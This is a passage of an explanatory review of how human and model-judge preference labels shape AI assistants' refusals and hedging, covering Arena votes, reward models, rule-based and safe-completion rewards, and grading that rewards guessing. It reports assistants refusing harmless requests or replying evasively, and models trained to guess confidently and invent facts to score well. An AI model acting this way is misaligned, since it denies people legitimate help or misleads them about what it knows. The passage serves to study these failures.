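| Refuses to answer | +0.01 (0.00 to 0.01) | 5% | 59% | 0–100% |
| Acknowledges limitations or uncertainty | +0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) | 14% | 53% | 32–74% |
| More confident statements | +0.06 (0.05 to 0.07) | 22% | 65% | 51–78% |
| More ethical considerations | +0.08 (0.07 to 0.09) | 27% | 66% | 54–77% |

Whether GPT-4-Turbo preferred every refusal or none of them, the difference in strength would have been too small to appear in the published table. The comparison therefore can't confirm or contradict Pasch's finding that GPT-4o is more lenient than users toward ethical refusals. The ranges for confidence and ethical considerations are narrower, and they show at least that GPT-4-Turbo leaned the same way as people. Findeis and colleagues have released Gemini's marks for the MultiPref pairs, so anyone could calculate the missing figures without new data.

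MultiPref's human annotators slightly preferred refusals, at 59%, while Arena users rejected them by seven to one. The harmlessness prompts in MultiPref probably explain much of the difference.

### Features learned from the responses

A fixed list of traits can't reveal preferences for traits that aren't on it. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use a program to find how responses differ before they consider the votes. They convert each response into a list of 1,536 numbers with a standard OpenAI model, then subtract one response's list from the other's. The result represents how the two responses differ, but people can't interpret the numbers directly.

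They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. An autoencoder is a small neural network that converts its input into a set of features and rebuilds the input from them, and a sparse one may use only a few features at a time. This one has 32 features and uses about four per pair. A positive value means the first response has more of the feature, and a negative value means the second has more.

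Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs on which a feature has a large value and describes what separates the responses, for example "uses emojis". A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the model's marks don't correlate with the feature's values. Only in the last step do they use the labels, in a logistic regression:

P(first response wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

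where z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count and σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A negative β means that people tend to reject the response with more of the feature, even when the two responses are equally long.

To make β easier to interpret, Movva and colleagues convert it into a change in win rate. This is the predicted chance that the first response wins when it has more of the feature, minus its chance when the second response has more. In an evenly balanced dataset, a change of −31 points means that the response with more of the feature wins about 34.5% of the time. The scale is therefore like that of kappa.

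The features predicted which response people preferred with an average ROC-AUC of 0.67 across five datasets, where 0.5 is guessing. A reward model trained on the same data achieved 0.77. The features did almost as well as the reward model on the Arena data, but on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's crowdworker data, they achieved only 30% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. One possible reason is that the regression gives refusals a single effect, although HH-RLHF's helpfulness and harmlessness tasks reward them differently.

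As a further check, the researchers compared these features with the written explanations that some annotators in the Community Alignment dataset had given for their choices. About 60% of the explanations mentioned at least one of the four features the autoencoder had used for the pair. Four features picked at random matched 33% of the time, so the language model that did the matching must have accepted fairly loose matches, but the gap is still large.

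Movva and colleagues also compared the top ten features from their method with the top ten principles from Inverse Constitutional AI on each of five datasets. Of their 50 features, 43 had a statistically significant link to the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 extracted principles. Each method added information the other lacked, and on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF the extracted principles held up better when both were in the same regression. But none of the principles extracted from the Arena data captured users' preference for unsafe responses.

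The filter in Inverse Constitutional AI probably explains some of that failure. A language model found an explicit refusal in 8.8% of Movva and colleagues' Arena pairs, so a principle about refusing would have fallen just below the filter's default threshold of 10%. A developer who relied on the extracted principles would have missed one of the strongest preferences in the data because few pairs reveal it.

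### Which datasets favour refusals

Movva and colleagues applied their method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. For each dataset, the table shows the feature from their lists most closely related to refusing.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Pairs with the feature | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 points | 27% | Favoured |
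| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 points | 9% | Favoured |
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 points | 16% | Disfavoured |
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer instead of refusing or replying briefly | +44 points | 23% | Disfavoured |
| Tulu 3 | Fulfils requests that violate content guidelines instead of refusing | +10 points | 15% | Disfavoured |
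| Community Alignment | None | – | – | Not measured |
| Reddit | None | – | – | Not measured |

Annotators favored refusals in the two datasets where they judged safety and disfavored them in the three where they gave more general preferences. The last two datasets can't show a preference for or against refusals. The Community Alignment responses come from a single model told to give four answers reflecting different values, and the responses differ far more in content than in whether they answer the question. The Reddit responses are comments written by people and ranked by votes, and a commenter who doesn't want to answer a question can ignore it.

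Even the datasets that favour refusals don't favour every kind. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a definitive answer gained 9 points over hedging or refusing, although complying with harmful requests lost far more. In HH-RLHF, responses that offered apologies, refusals or pleasantries in place of substance lost 3 points. These annotators seem to have wanted refusals of harmful requests and answers to everything else, which is more reasonable than favouring refusals in general.

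The Arena users' preference is more worrying. In the pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature, Movva and colleagues found that the refusals were mostly correct and that the other response often contained unsafe material. They then reversed the labels on such pairs to make a reward model safer. A separate feature, for avoiding sexual descriptions, lost 14 points, and the loss barely changed when they excluded pairs with an explicit refusal. Some Arena users must therefore have been voting for the content itself, and the low win rate of refusals partly measures how attractive the alternative was.

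The 31-point effect in the Arena looks much milder than the result in Feedback Forensics, where refusals won only one vote in eight. The two studies use different samples and the regression controls for length, but the main reason is probably that they count different things as refusals. The autoencoder's feature appears in 16% of pairs, nearly twice the share with an explicit refusal, so it must include many responses that are only partly evasive and lose less often. Multiplying the effect by how often the feature appears gives −0.31 × 0.16, or about −0.05, the same as the strength in Feedback Forensics. The two methods therefore give about the same estimate of how much refusals affect votes overall, but different estimates of the effect of each refusal.

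Movva and colleagues' results on uncertainty are less consistent. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering directly lost responses 14 points in HH-RLHF, and expressing uncertainty instead of answering lost them 10 in PRISM. A cautious, noncommittal style lost 21 points in the Arena, and a definitive answer gained 8 on Reddit. But PRISM's raters also marked down definitive opinions by 8 points, and Community Alignment's annotators were indifferent to answers that depended on the user's circumstances.

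The phrase "instead of answering" matters because Feedback Forensics found almost no preference in PRISM against responses that acknowledged more uncertainty, a trait that includes both hedged answers and abstentions. Together, the two results suggest that PRISM's raters dislike getting no answer but hardly mind a hedged one. The same could be true in HH-RLHF. The feature there combines expressing uncertainty with deflecting, so its 14 points can't be read as a penalty for hedging.

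### Overlapping traits and uncertain causes

Both methods measure traits that tend to occur together. Gemini's marks for "refuses to answer" and "more avoidant tone" largely agree, so adding their strengths of −0.05 and −0.07 would count many of the same votes twice. Confident responses also tend to be longer and, by Gemini's marks, more factually correct, a trait with a strength of 0.11 in the Arena, so voters might have rewarded length or accuracy rather than confident wording. Length can't explain the result for refusals, though, because the longer Arena response won only about 58% of the votes, while 87% went against refusals.

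A second weakness is that a language model decides which response counts as refusing or as more confident. Two Feedback Forensics researchers labelled 101 Arena pairs for ten traits without seeing Gemini's marks. Gemini agreed with them on whether refusing was relevant in 97% of pairs. But the two responses differ on refusal in only about 7% of pairs, so a model that never marked a refusal would have scored about 93%. When Gemini and the researchers both found refusing relevant, they always agreed on which response refused, though a sample of 101 can include only a handful of such pairs.

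Confidence is much harder to mark. The two researchers agreed barely more than chance on when the trait was relevant (kappa 0.10), and when both thought it was relevant, they chose the same response in only 67% of pairs. Acknowledging uncertainty wasn't among the ten traits, so nobody has checked Gemini's marks for it against human marks.

The choice of annotating model also matters. In another part of the study, Gemini and Claude Haiku 4.5 compared newer models' responses with GPT-4o's. Gemini rated GPT-5.1 Chat as less confident than GPT-4o, with a strength of −0.12, while Claude rated it as clearly more confident, at +0.44. That test didn't use votes, but the disagreement suggests that the Arena's strength of +0.10 for confidence could easily change with a different annotator.

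Neither method shows that a trait caused people to vote as they did, as both research teams acknowledge. Movva and colleagues give an example unrelated to refusals. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized sustainability lost 34 points, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as left-wing or centrist. The researchers read the pairs and found that sustainability was usually off topic, so annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant answers. In one pair, for example, the user had wanted an outfit for a formal event.

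Similarly, answers that expressed uncertainty may have lost votes because they were more often wrong. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn to avoid such a feature whether or not it caused the votes. Separating the effect of hedging from the effect of errors would take a test like EMBER's in which people choose between an answer and its hedged version.

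## What each scoring pattern teaches an assistant about refusing

An assistant trained on labels in which refusals usually lose learns to refuse less, whatever the reason for the losses. The size of the change depends on the labels and on how far the developer lets the assistant move away from its starting model.

### From win/loss ratios to refusal rates

In theory, training multiplies the probability of a response with score r by exp(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drift, and then rescales. If the model either refuses a prompt or gives an ordinary answer, the rescaling cancels out and leaves a rule about odds:

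odds of refusing after training = odds of refusing before training × exp(Δ/β),

where Δ is the refusal's score minus the ordinary answer's score. By the Bradley–Terry formula, exp(Δ) is the odds that the refusal beats the ordinary answer in a comparison. When β is 1, training multiplies the odds of refusing by exactly that number. When β is 0.25, it multiplies them by the fourth power of that number, so a moderate preference in the labels becomes a strong one in the assistant.

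The win/loss ratios from Pasch's comparison of users and model judges give an estimate of exp(Δ). Among users, ethical refusals won 0.16 comparisons for every one they lost and ordinary answers won 1.09, so the estimate is 0.16/1.09, or about 0.15. If the starting model refuses a prompt 30% of the time (odds of 0.43) and β is 1, training on the users' labels reduces the odds to about 0.063, a refusal rate of 6%.

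The table repeats the calculation for each evaluator. Its last two columns count a tie as half a win for each side instead of leaving ties out.

| Source of labels | Estimate of exp(Δ) | Refusal rate, β = 1 | Refusal rate, β = 0.25 | β = 1, ties as half a win | β = 0.25, ties as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 0.16 / 1.09 = 0.15 | 6% | 0.02% | 14% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.62 / 1.05 = 0.59 | 20% | 5% | 22% | 7% |
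| Llama 3 70B | 0.46 / 1.09 = 0.42 | 15% | 1.3% | 18% | 2.5% |

This is arithmetic on averages, and Pasch did not train any assistants. The division also assumes that refusals and ordinary answers faced the same opponents, but refusals often faced other refusals. The users' estimate agrees with Findeis and colleagues, who found that when only one response refused, the refusal won about one Arena vote in eight, or odds of 0.14. Ties make more difference, since counting them as half a win shrinks the gap between users and GPT-4o at β = 1 from 14 points to 8.

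The refusal rate starts at 30% and falls in every cell of the table. Both judges still preferred ordinary answers overall, so their labels also reduce refusals, but by less than the users' labels do. A judge's labels raise the refusal rate only on prompts where refusals win more often than they lose.

An average score can hide opposite preferences on different prompts. A judge might prefer refusing by three to one when the user asks how to build a weapon, and prefer answering by three to one when the user asks for a crude joke. If the starting model refuses both requests 30% of the time, training with β (the penalty for moving away from the starting model) at 1 raises the refusal rate to 56% for the weapon request and lowers it to 12.5% for the joke. With β at 0.25, the rates are 97% and 0.5%. If the reward model couldn't tell the two requests apart, refusals would win half the time overall,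 and both rates would stay at 30%.

Pasch separated the prompts flagged by the moderation tool from the rest for users' votes but not for the judges' verdicts. Applied to the users' figures, the same calculation at β = 1 lowers the refusal rate from 30% to 5% on unflagged prompts and 9% on flagged ones. Arena votes would therefore teach an assistant to rarely refuse, even when asked for violent, hateful or illegal content.

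Training usually stops short of the theoretical optimum, and an assistant carries habits from one kind of prompt to another. Experiments with trained models are therefore a better guide than theory to the size of these effects. The earliest experiments produced errors in the opposite direction.

### Evasive answers in early harmlessness training

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that some early versions of its assistant gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The paper concludes that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. Replying "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score very well on a red-teaming prompt. This only requires a model to recognize harmful requests, which is easier to learn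 than giving good help.

The scores fit that account. On red-teaming prompts, the assistant scored near the top of the range that the crowdworkers' comparisons covered, and it scored in the ordinary range on helpfulness prompts.

How the researchers collected the data also made it hard for the assistant to learn a better refusal. Because red teamers picked the more harmful response at each step, the data contained few examples of a good reply to a harmful request after the first exchange. The researchers had hoped for what they called a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it, but their comparisons mostly showed the model what to avoid.

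The researchers partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. That adds cases in which refusing scores worse than helping, but it doesn't change the score of a curt refusal on a harmful prompt. The remedy works only if the reward model can distinguish the two kinds of prompt, and larger models did this better. When the researchers increased the weight on harmlessness tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness comparisons fell by 7.4% for the smallest reward model and 1.5% for the largest.

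*Constitutional AI* tried to reduce the evasiveness by training on AI-generated labels. In the first stage, the researchers gave a helpful assistant prompts that provoked harmful replies. They had it criticize each reply according to a written principle and rewrite it, then trained it on the rewritten replies. In the second stage, they trained a reward model on 182,831 harmlessness comparisons by a model judge and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons by humans.

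The researchers describe the resulting assistant as "virtually never evasive". It declined harmful requests and explained its objections. Crowdworkers rated it more harmless than assistants trained on human harmlessness labels.

That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing human labels with AI labels, because the crowdworkers' instructions also changed. In the earlier project, the researchers asked crowdworkers to choose based only on harm. For the new ratings, they told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful, open reply to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The assistant trained on human labels learned from choices made under the old instructions, but crowdworkers rated it under the new ones. Its harmlessness rating declined late in training, which the researchers attribute to growing evasiveness. Human labels collected under the new instructions might also have prevented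 the evasiveness, but the researchers didn't train an assistant on them.

The judge in this project also differed from those Pasch tested. It was either a language model with no assistant training or an assistant trained only to be helpful, so it had no harmlessness training that could make it favour refusals. How it scored refusals depended mostly on the written principles. The experiment shows that a developer can use a model judge without teaching an assistant to be evasive, but it doesn't show how a general-purpose assistant would behave as the judge.

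Too much training on AI labels made the assistant harsh towards users who made harmful requests, or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies. Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory or over-reactive replies seemed to help.

Limiting the judge's certainty also made the assistant's responses less extreme. A judge that reasoned step by step was almost always nearly certain of its verdict, and the assistant learned to give more extreme responses. The researchers therefore kept the judge's stated probabilities between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% label corresponds to a score gap of only 0.4, while a 99% label corresponds to a gap of 4.6. With a smaller gap, training pushes the assistant much less strongly toward an extreme.

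### Reversing votes for unsafe answers

Arena votes create the opposite problem, because users often preferred unsafe content to a correct refusal. To study the effect, Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model (Llama 3.2 3B) on Arena data and tested it on RewardBench 2, which checks whether a reward model scores the best response highest.

On the safety questions, the reward model was right 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, because it had learned to prefer the wrong responses. Movva and colleagues then reversed the labels on the pairs that showed the refusal feature most strongly. After 1,000 reversals, accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%. Accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

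The gain is large for so few changes, but the reward model is still right on only 46% of safety questions. No assistant was trained with it in the experiment, either. Such an assistant might refuse more harmless requests, and testing whether the reward model recognizes safe responses wouldn't necessarily reveal that. Choosing only the strongest examples limits this risk, because Movva and colleagues had checked that refusals were correct in such pairs. Reversing every vote against a refusal would be much cruder, since many of those votes concerned harmless requests.

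Developers also use Arena votes to rank models, and the same reversals changed the rankings. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points on the Elo scale, which predicts how often one model will beat another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. After that gain, it would be expected to win about 66% of its decided comparisons against a model it had previously matched. A developer who chose between models by their original Arena rank would have been penalizing some of them for refusing toxic requests.

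### Rewards that depend on the request

Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often 21 current open models refused harmless prompts and how often they complied with harmful ones. This suggests that training may be able to reduce evasiveness without allowing more harm, though the history so far could suggest a tradeoff.

| Model | Refused harmless prompts | Complied with harmful prompts |
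|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Qwen 2.5 rarely made either mistake and Airavata often made both. The last column depends heavily on the choice of judge. Al Hasan and Biswas also found that the pattern persists within model families. Successive Llama models refused a fair number of harmless prompts but almost never complied with harmful ones, and Qwen models refused few harmless prompts in every generation. They attribute this to the developers' training objectives, which is plausible, but model families also differ in their data, and the study compared too few generations for the difference between families to reach statistical significance.

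An assistant that makes few mistakes of either kind needs a reward that distinguishes between requests. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, built one at OpenAI after finding that human labelling wasn't enough. Their annotators had labelled similar prompts for several months and had detailed guidelines for scoring responses from 1 to 7, but an assistant trained with their labels added to the data still refused about 15% of harmless prompts.

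Mu and colleagues replaced the human safety labels with rules. Their policy assigns each type of request one of three ideal responses, which are to comply, to refuse briefly, or to refuse with empathy, as when a user asks about methods of self-harm. A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that short statements about a response are true, such as "contains judgmental language that criticizes the user's request". The total reward is

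R(total) = R(helpfulness) + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … ,

where R(helpfulness) comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness preferences, each φ is one of the grader's probabilities or a combination of them, and each w is a weight. The researchers set the weights so that, for each prompt, the ideal response scores at least one point above a flawed refusal, and a flawed refusal at least one point above disallowed content. They needed to label only 518 responses by hand, which they used to tune the grader's instructions.

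Members of the research team then compared three assistants without knowing which was which, using 283 prompts that should be answered and 70 that should be refused.

| Safety training | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness preferences only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Training on rules removed most of the unnecessary refusals but made the responses somewhat less safe. The drop in safety was clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, where the grader found no unsafe content in 99.8% of responses after training on human labels and 96.0% after training on rules. Mu and colleagues combine safety and unnecessary refusals into one score, 97.1 for the rules and 91.7 for the human labels, but this treats a refused joke and a harmful answer as equally bad. A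 developer who is more worried about harm could reasonably prefer the human labels.

Mu and colleagues found that assistants trained with smaller graders refused more harmless prompts, apparently because a weak grader mostly rewards refusal. So a grader can cause over-refusal by making mistakes, even if it has no preference for refusing.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* uses separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts. For a harmful prompt, the reward depends on how safe OpenAI's moderation tool rates the final answer. For a harmless prompt, it is the average of a reward model's score and the GPT-5-mini rating that is lower for refusals. Without the harmless prompts, the assistant could get the full reward by refusing everything.

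The researchers then added a reward for the reasoning that a model writes before it answers a harmful prompt. This reward rises as the reasoning becomes more harmful, up to a cap, so it competes with the reward for a safe answer. They had found that four open models rarely reasoned about harmful readings of a prompt, and that the models' answers tended to be harmful when they did. They argue that a model that can reason through a harmful reading and still answer safely should have less need to refuse a request just because it looks alarming.

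Their first two attempts failed. When both rewards applied to the whole output, the reasoning grew steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. When the researchers skipped outputs whose answers were already fully safe, the reasoning became less harmful, which defeated the purpose. The method worked once they applied the reasoning reward only to the reasoning and the answer reward only to the answer.

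The finished model scored 0.930 on a measure that combines resistance to attacks with willingness to answer harmless prompts that look harmful, compared with 0.892 for a version trained the same way without the reasoning reward. The model has only 1.5 billion parameters, and the result may not hold for larger ones. Harmful reasoning would itself be dangerous in any product that shows it to users.

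Separate rewards taught the model more about when to refuse than about how to refuse. A curt refusal earns the full answer reward on a harmful prompt. In the paper's example, the model reasons through a blackmail request and then replies, "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." OpenAI's rules had the same effect because they treated a short apology and a statement of inability as the ideal reply to most disallowed requests. In Zheng and colleagues' user study, people rated that kind of refusal lowest on every measure.

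### Credit for partial answers

OpenAI later changed what it rewarded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method used for GPT-5, which judges the safety of the response instead of classifying the request. Its motivating example is a pair of requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which was trained to refuse, answered the more technical wording in full but flatly refused a slightly blunter one.

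The new reward multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety. A serious violation of the content policy has a safety score of 0 and a minor one falls somewhere in between. Helpfulness can be direct, when the response does what the user asked, or indirect, when it offers relevant alternatives or a clear, well-reasoned refusal.

It matters that the scores are multiplied rather than added. Suppose a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, a general overview has h = 0.6 and s = 1, and complete dangerous instructions have h = 1 and s = 0. Adding the scores gives 1.1, 1.6 and 1.0, so the dangerous instructions score almost as high as the refusal. Multiplying them gives 0.1, 0.6 and 0, so the overview scores much higher than the refusal and the dangerous instructions score zero.

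OpenAI also changed the test in its policy on illegal activity from whether the user was seeking advice for wrongdoing to whether the response would make harm materially easier. A broad account of how car thieves work is now acceptable, for example, but the model should still refuse a user who openly states an intention to cause harm.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. A language model graded their responses to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The version trained with the method was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on the rest, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. Among safe responses, its helpfulness score on a scale from 1 to 4 was slightly higher for harmless and ambiguous requests and more than a point higher for malicious ones.

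That last gain is smaller than it sounds. The grader's instructions gave a flat refusal 1 point and a response with safety education or general guidance 2 points. A model could therefore score a point higher on malicious requests by adding safety advice to its refusals, which the training reward encouraged.

Ratings from people are better evidence. External reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. They judged 90% of the new version's responses safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse, and found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the older one in 30%. They also preferred the new version when asked which response best balanced helpfulness with avoiding harm. The study comes from the company that developed the method, but it is the clearest evidence here that a reward can move an assistant away from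 bare refusals without making it less safe.

Yuan and colleagues report larger improvements from o3 to GPT-5. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 43% of o3's unsafe responses had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 15% of GPT-5's. The two models differ in many other ways, so some of the improvement may not come from safe completions.

Rewarding partial answers also corrects older reward models' tendency to score partial compliance poorly. GPT-5's answer to the fireworks question openly declines to give the figures, then names the relevant safety standards and offers to draft a checklist for suppliers. But it differs slightly from the partial answers that people preferred in the study by Zheng and colleagues, which never mentioned that anything was missing.

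OpenAI's reviewers compared safe completions only with the older approach, so it isn't known whether they would prefer an answer that hides what it leaves out. If they did, a reward based on their preferences would favour less honest responses. The definition of indirect helpfulness reduces this risk by giving credit for being open about a refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a broader shift in research from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. It proposes making refusals more constructive without changing when a model refuses.

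### Who should set the level of refusal

All of these methods depend on somebody's view of which requests deserve a refusal. One option is to let users decide by voting. None of the studies here argues for this outright, but there is a good case for it, because users know what they wanted and whether they got it. Most of the refusals that Arena users rejected were replies to requests that a moderation tool classified as harmless.

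Their votes can also expose mistakes a developer has overlooked. In the audit of 21 models, Llama 3 8B refused to answer a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. Most users would mark that down, while a judge trained to be cautious might not.

Model judges also raise a question of legitimacy. Pasch draws on earlier work that warns of a "control gap", in which systems make judgements according to values that users cannot influence. A model judge fits this description because its standards come from its developer's training and users have no obvious way to challenge them, whereas Arena votes at least come from people outside the company.

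The case against relying on votes is that the voter may not be the person harmed, as when a user wants to expose a phone owner's private messages. Movva and colleagues call many of the Arena's labels misaligned for similar reasons. By the odds rule, user labels would reduce refusals of flagged prompts from 30% to 9% at β = 1 and to about 0.1% at β = 0.25.

Competition makes this worse. Kireyev and Vitorino's market model implies that a developer whose assistant refuses requests in order to protect other people can lose both votes and customers.

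User votes are a much better guide to refusing when the user bears the consequences. Someone who asks about combining ibuprofen and paracetamol will live with the result, so their dislike of a refusal is a good reason to answer, though they may underestimate the risk. Votes are also useful for choosing between two ways of refusing, because a politer or better explained refusal doesn't harm anyone else. But when a request could injure a third party, the requester's vote shouldn't decide whether the assistant refuses.

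Human raters can take third parties into account if asked. OpenAI's reviewers did so when their instructions told them to weigh helpfulness against harm, and so did Anthropic's crowdworkers under their revised instructions. This gives more influence to whoever writes the instructions. Mu and colleagues assume that the "relevant stakeholders" have already agreed on a policy, and they treat how to design a good one as outside the scope of their paper.

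## What each scoring pattern teaches an assistant about expressing uncertainty

Confidence has a clearer standard than refusal, because deciding when to refuse means deciding whose interests count, and people can reasonably disagree about that. When an assistant says it is 70% sure, it should be right about 70% of the time, so we can work out which scoring patterns would teach it to meet that standard.

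### When hedging pays

An evaluator who knows the right answer should take points off for hedging a correct answer and add points for hedging a wrong one. Hedging then raises the expected score when the chance of being right is below gain / (loss + gain), where loss is the points a hedge takes off a correct answer and gain is the points it adds to a wrong one. Suppose an evaluator gives 1 to a plain correct answer, 0.8 to a hedged correct one, −0.5 to a hedged wrong one and −1 to a plain wrong one. The loss is 0.2 and the gain is 0.5, so the threshold is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. An assistant that is 90% likely to be right averages 0.80 with a plain answer and 0.67 with a hedged one, so it should answer plainly. At 50%, it averages 0 with a plain answer and 0.15 with a hedged one, so it should hedge. A developer who worries more about confident errors can lower the score of a plain wrong answer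 to −2, which raises the threshold to about 0.88.

If the evaluator takes off 0.4 points for any hedge, whether the answer is right or wrong, the assistant does best by always sounding certain, whatever the value of p. If the evaluator adds 0.4 points for any hedge instead, the assistant does best by always hedging. An assistant can learn when to hedge from the score only if the score treats hedges on right and wrong answers differently.

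The odds rule for refusals also applies to hedges. A starting model might hedge 60% of the answers it is likely to get wrong and 10% of those it is likely to get right. If evaluators prefer plain answers 60% of the time regardless of correctness, training with β at 0.25 cuts the odds of hedging to about a fifth in both groups, and the rates fall to 23% and 2%. The assistant still hedges more often when it is likely to be wrong, but it now gives more than three-quarters of those answers without a warning. The milder preference in Zhou and colleagues' annotation data, about 54.5 to 45.5, would leave rates of 42% and 5%.

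Most of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested were worse than a fixed mild penalty for hedging would suggest. They usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged, so an assistant loses points for hedging even when its answer is certain to be wrong.

An assistant can also state its confidence as a number, q, between 0 and 1. Suppose it believes its answer has probability p of being right. If the score subtracts (1 − q)² for a right answer and q² for a wrong one, the expected loss is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q = p, so the assistant does best by stating its confidence honestly. A simpler score might add q points for a right answer and subtract q points for a wrong one. Its expected value is q(2p − 1), so the assistant does best by claiming complete confidence whenever p is above one half and none whenever p is below it.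 Although this score depends on correctness, it teaches the assistant to exaggerate both its confidence and its doubt.

### "I don't know" under right-or-wrong grading

A typical test of a language model gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a chance p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining and scores better on average whenever p is above zero.

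In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the main reason models keep inventing facts. They compare two similar models, one that admits when it is unsure and one that always guesses. Suppose each knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first model scores 60 with no wrong answers, while the second scores about 70 with about 30 wrong answers. Kalai and his co-authors also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

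Kalai and colleagues also explain why models give wrong answers. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They show that any model trained this way can also be used to test whether a statement is valid, by accepting statements to which the model gives more than a certain probability. The model then produces errors at a rate of at least roughly twice the error rate of that test. The test does well on spelling, which follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't recognize one it has never seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

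This result is about the model before further training. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, so later training could in principle remove the invented birthdays by rewarding abstention. Kalai and colleagues think it mostly doesn't remove them, because developers want high scores on tests that give abstention no credit. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that grade answers as right or wrong. The one exception it lists is WildBench, where judges use a ten-point scale, though the scoring guide appears to put "I don't know" below a fair answer with small inventions.

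Benchmarks measure finished models and don't train them, so the argument depends on what developers do to raise the scores. Models may also guess because they can't tell what they don't know. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both lack of ability and bad incentives as causes but don't separate them by experiment.

In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) came close to testing the incentive by training two Qwen3 models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. In one version of the training, a correct solution earned +1 and anything else, including a refusal, earned −1. The 8-billion-parameter model declined 14% of the puzzles before training and 0.3% afterwards, and the 14-billion-parameter model went from 8% to 2%. The theory predicts this drop when a refusal and a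 wrong answer earn the same reward. The drop didn't carry over reliably to Sudoku, where the smaller model declined slightly more often than before.

Grading can discourage guessing by taking off k points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then scores p − k(1 − p) on average, so answering raises the expected score only when p is above k/(k + 1). The threshold is one half if k is 1 and 0.8 if k is 4. With k at 4, the model that guessed on 40 questions scores −50 and the one that abstained scores 60. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) grades commercial question-answering products this way. The companies weren't told about the penalty, so the scores reflect how readily each product already abstains.

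Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because a few extra hallucination tests would not outweigh the many that reward guessing. Setting the penalty for wrong answers is difficult, because a wrong drug dose and a wrong capital city deserve different penalties. A benchmark that mixes subjects has to use one penalty throughout or state a confidence threshold with each question.

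### Too much hedging, then too much confidence

In 2022, OpenAI's researchers reported that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT trained on human preferences, sometimes hedged on questions with clear answers. They suspected this was partly because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, or openness about the limits of one's knowledge. A labeller who can't check every fact may well give humble wording a fixed bonus wherever it appears. The researchers did not test this explanation.

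Later models trained on preferences tend to err the other way. Leng and colleagues compared two models before and after preference training, Llama 3 8B, trained with a reward model, and Tulu 2 7B, trained with direct preference optimization. They asked each model to answer common-sense questions and rate its confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread out before preference training and clustered near the top of the scale afterwards.

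Higher confidence does not always mean worse calibration. Researchers usually measure calibration by expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary preference training made calibration worse, but their results for Llama 3 are mixed. The error fell in nine of the twelve comparisons, for example from 20.8 to 17.3 points on the common-sense questions. Accuracy on those questions rose from 72% to 76%, and an overconfident model's calibration error shrinks when it gets more questions right, even if its confidence stays the same.

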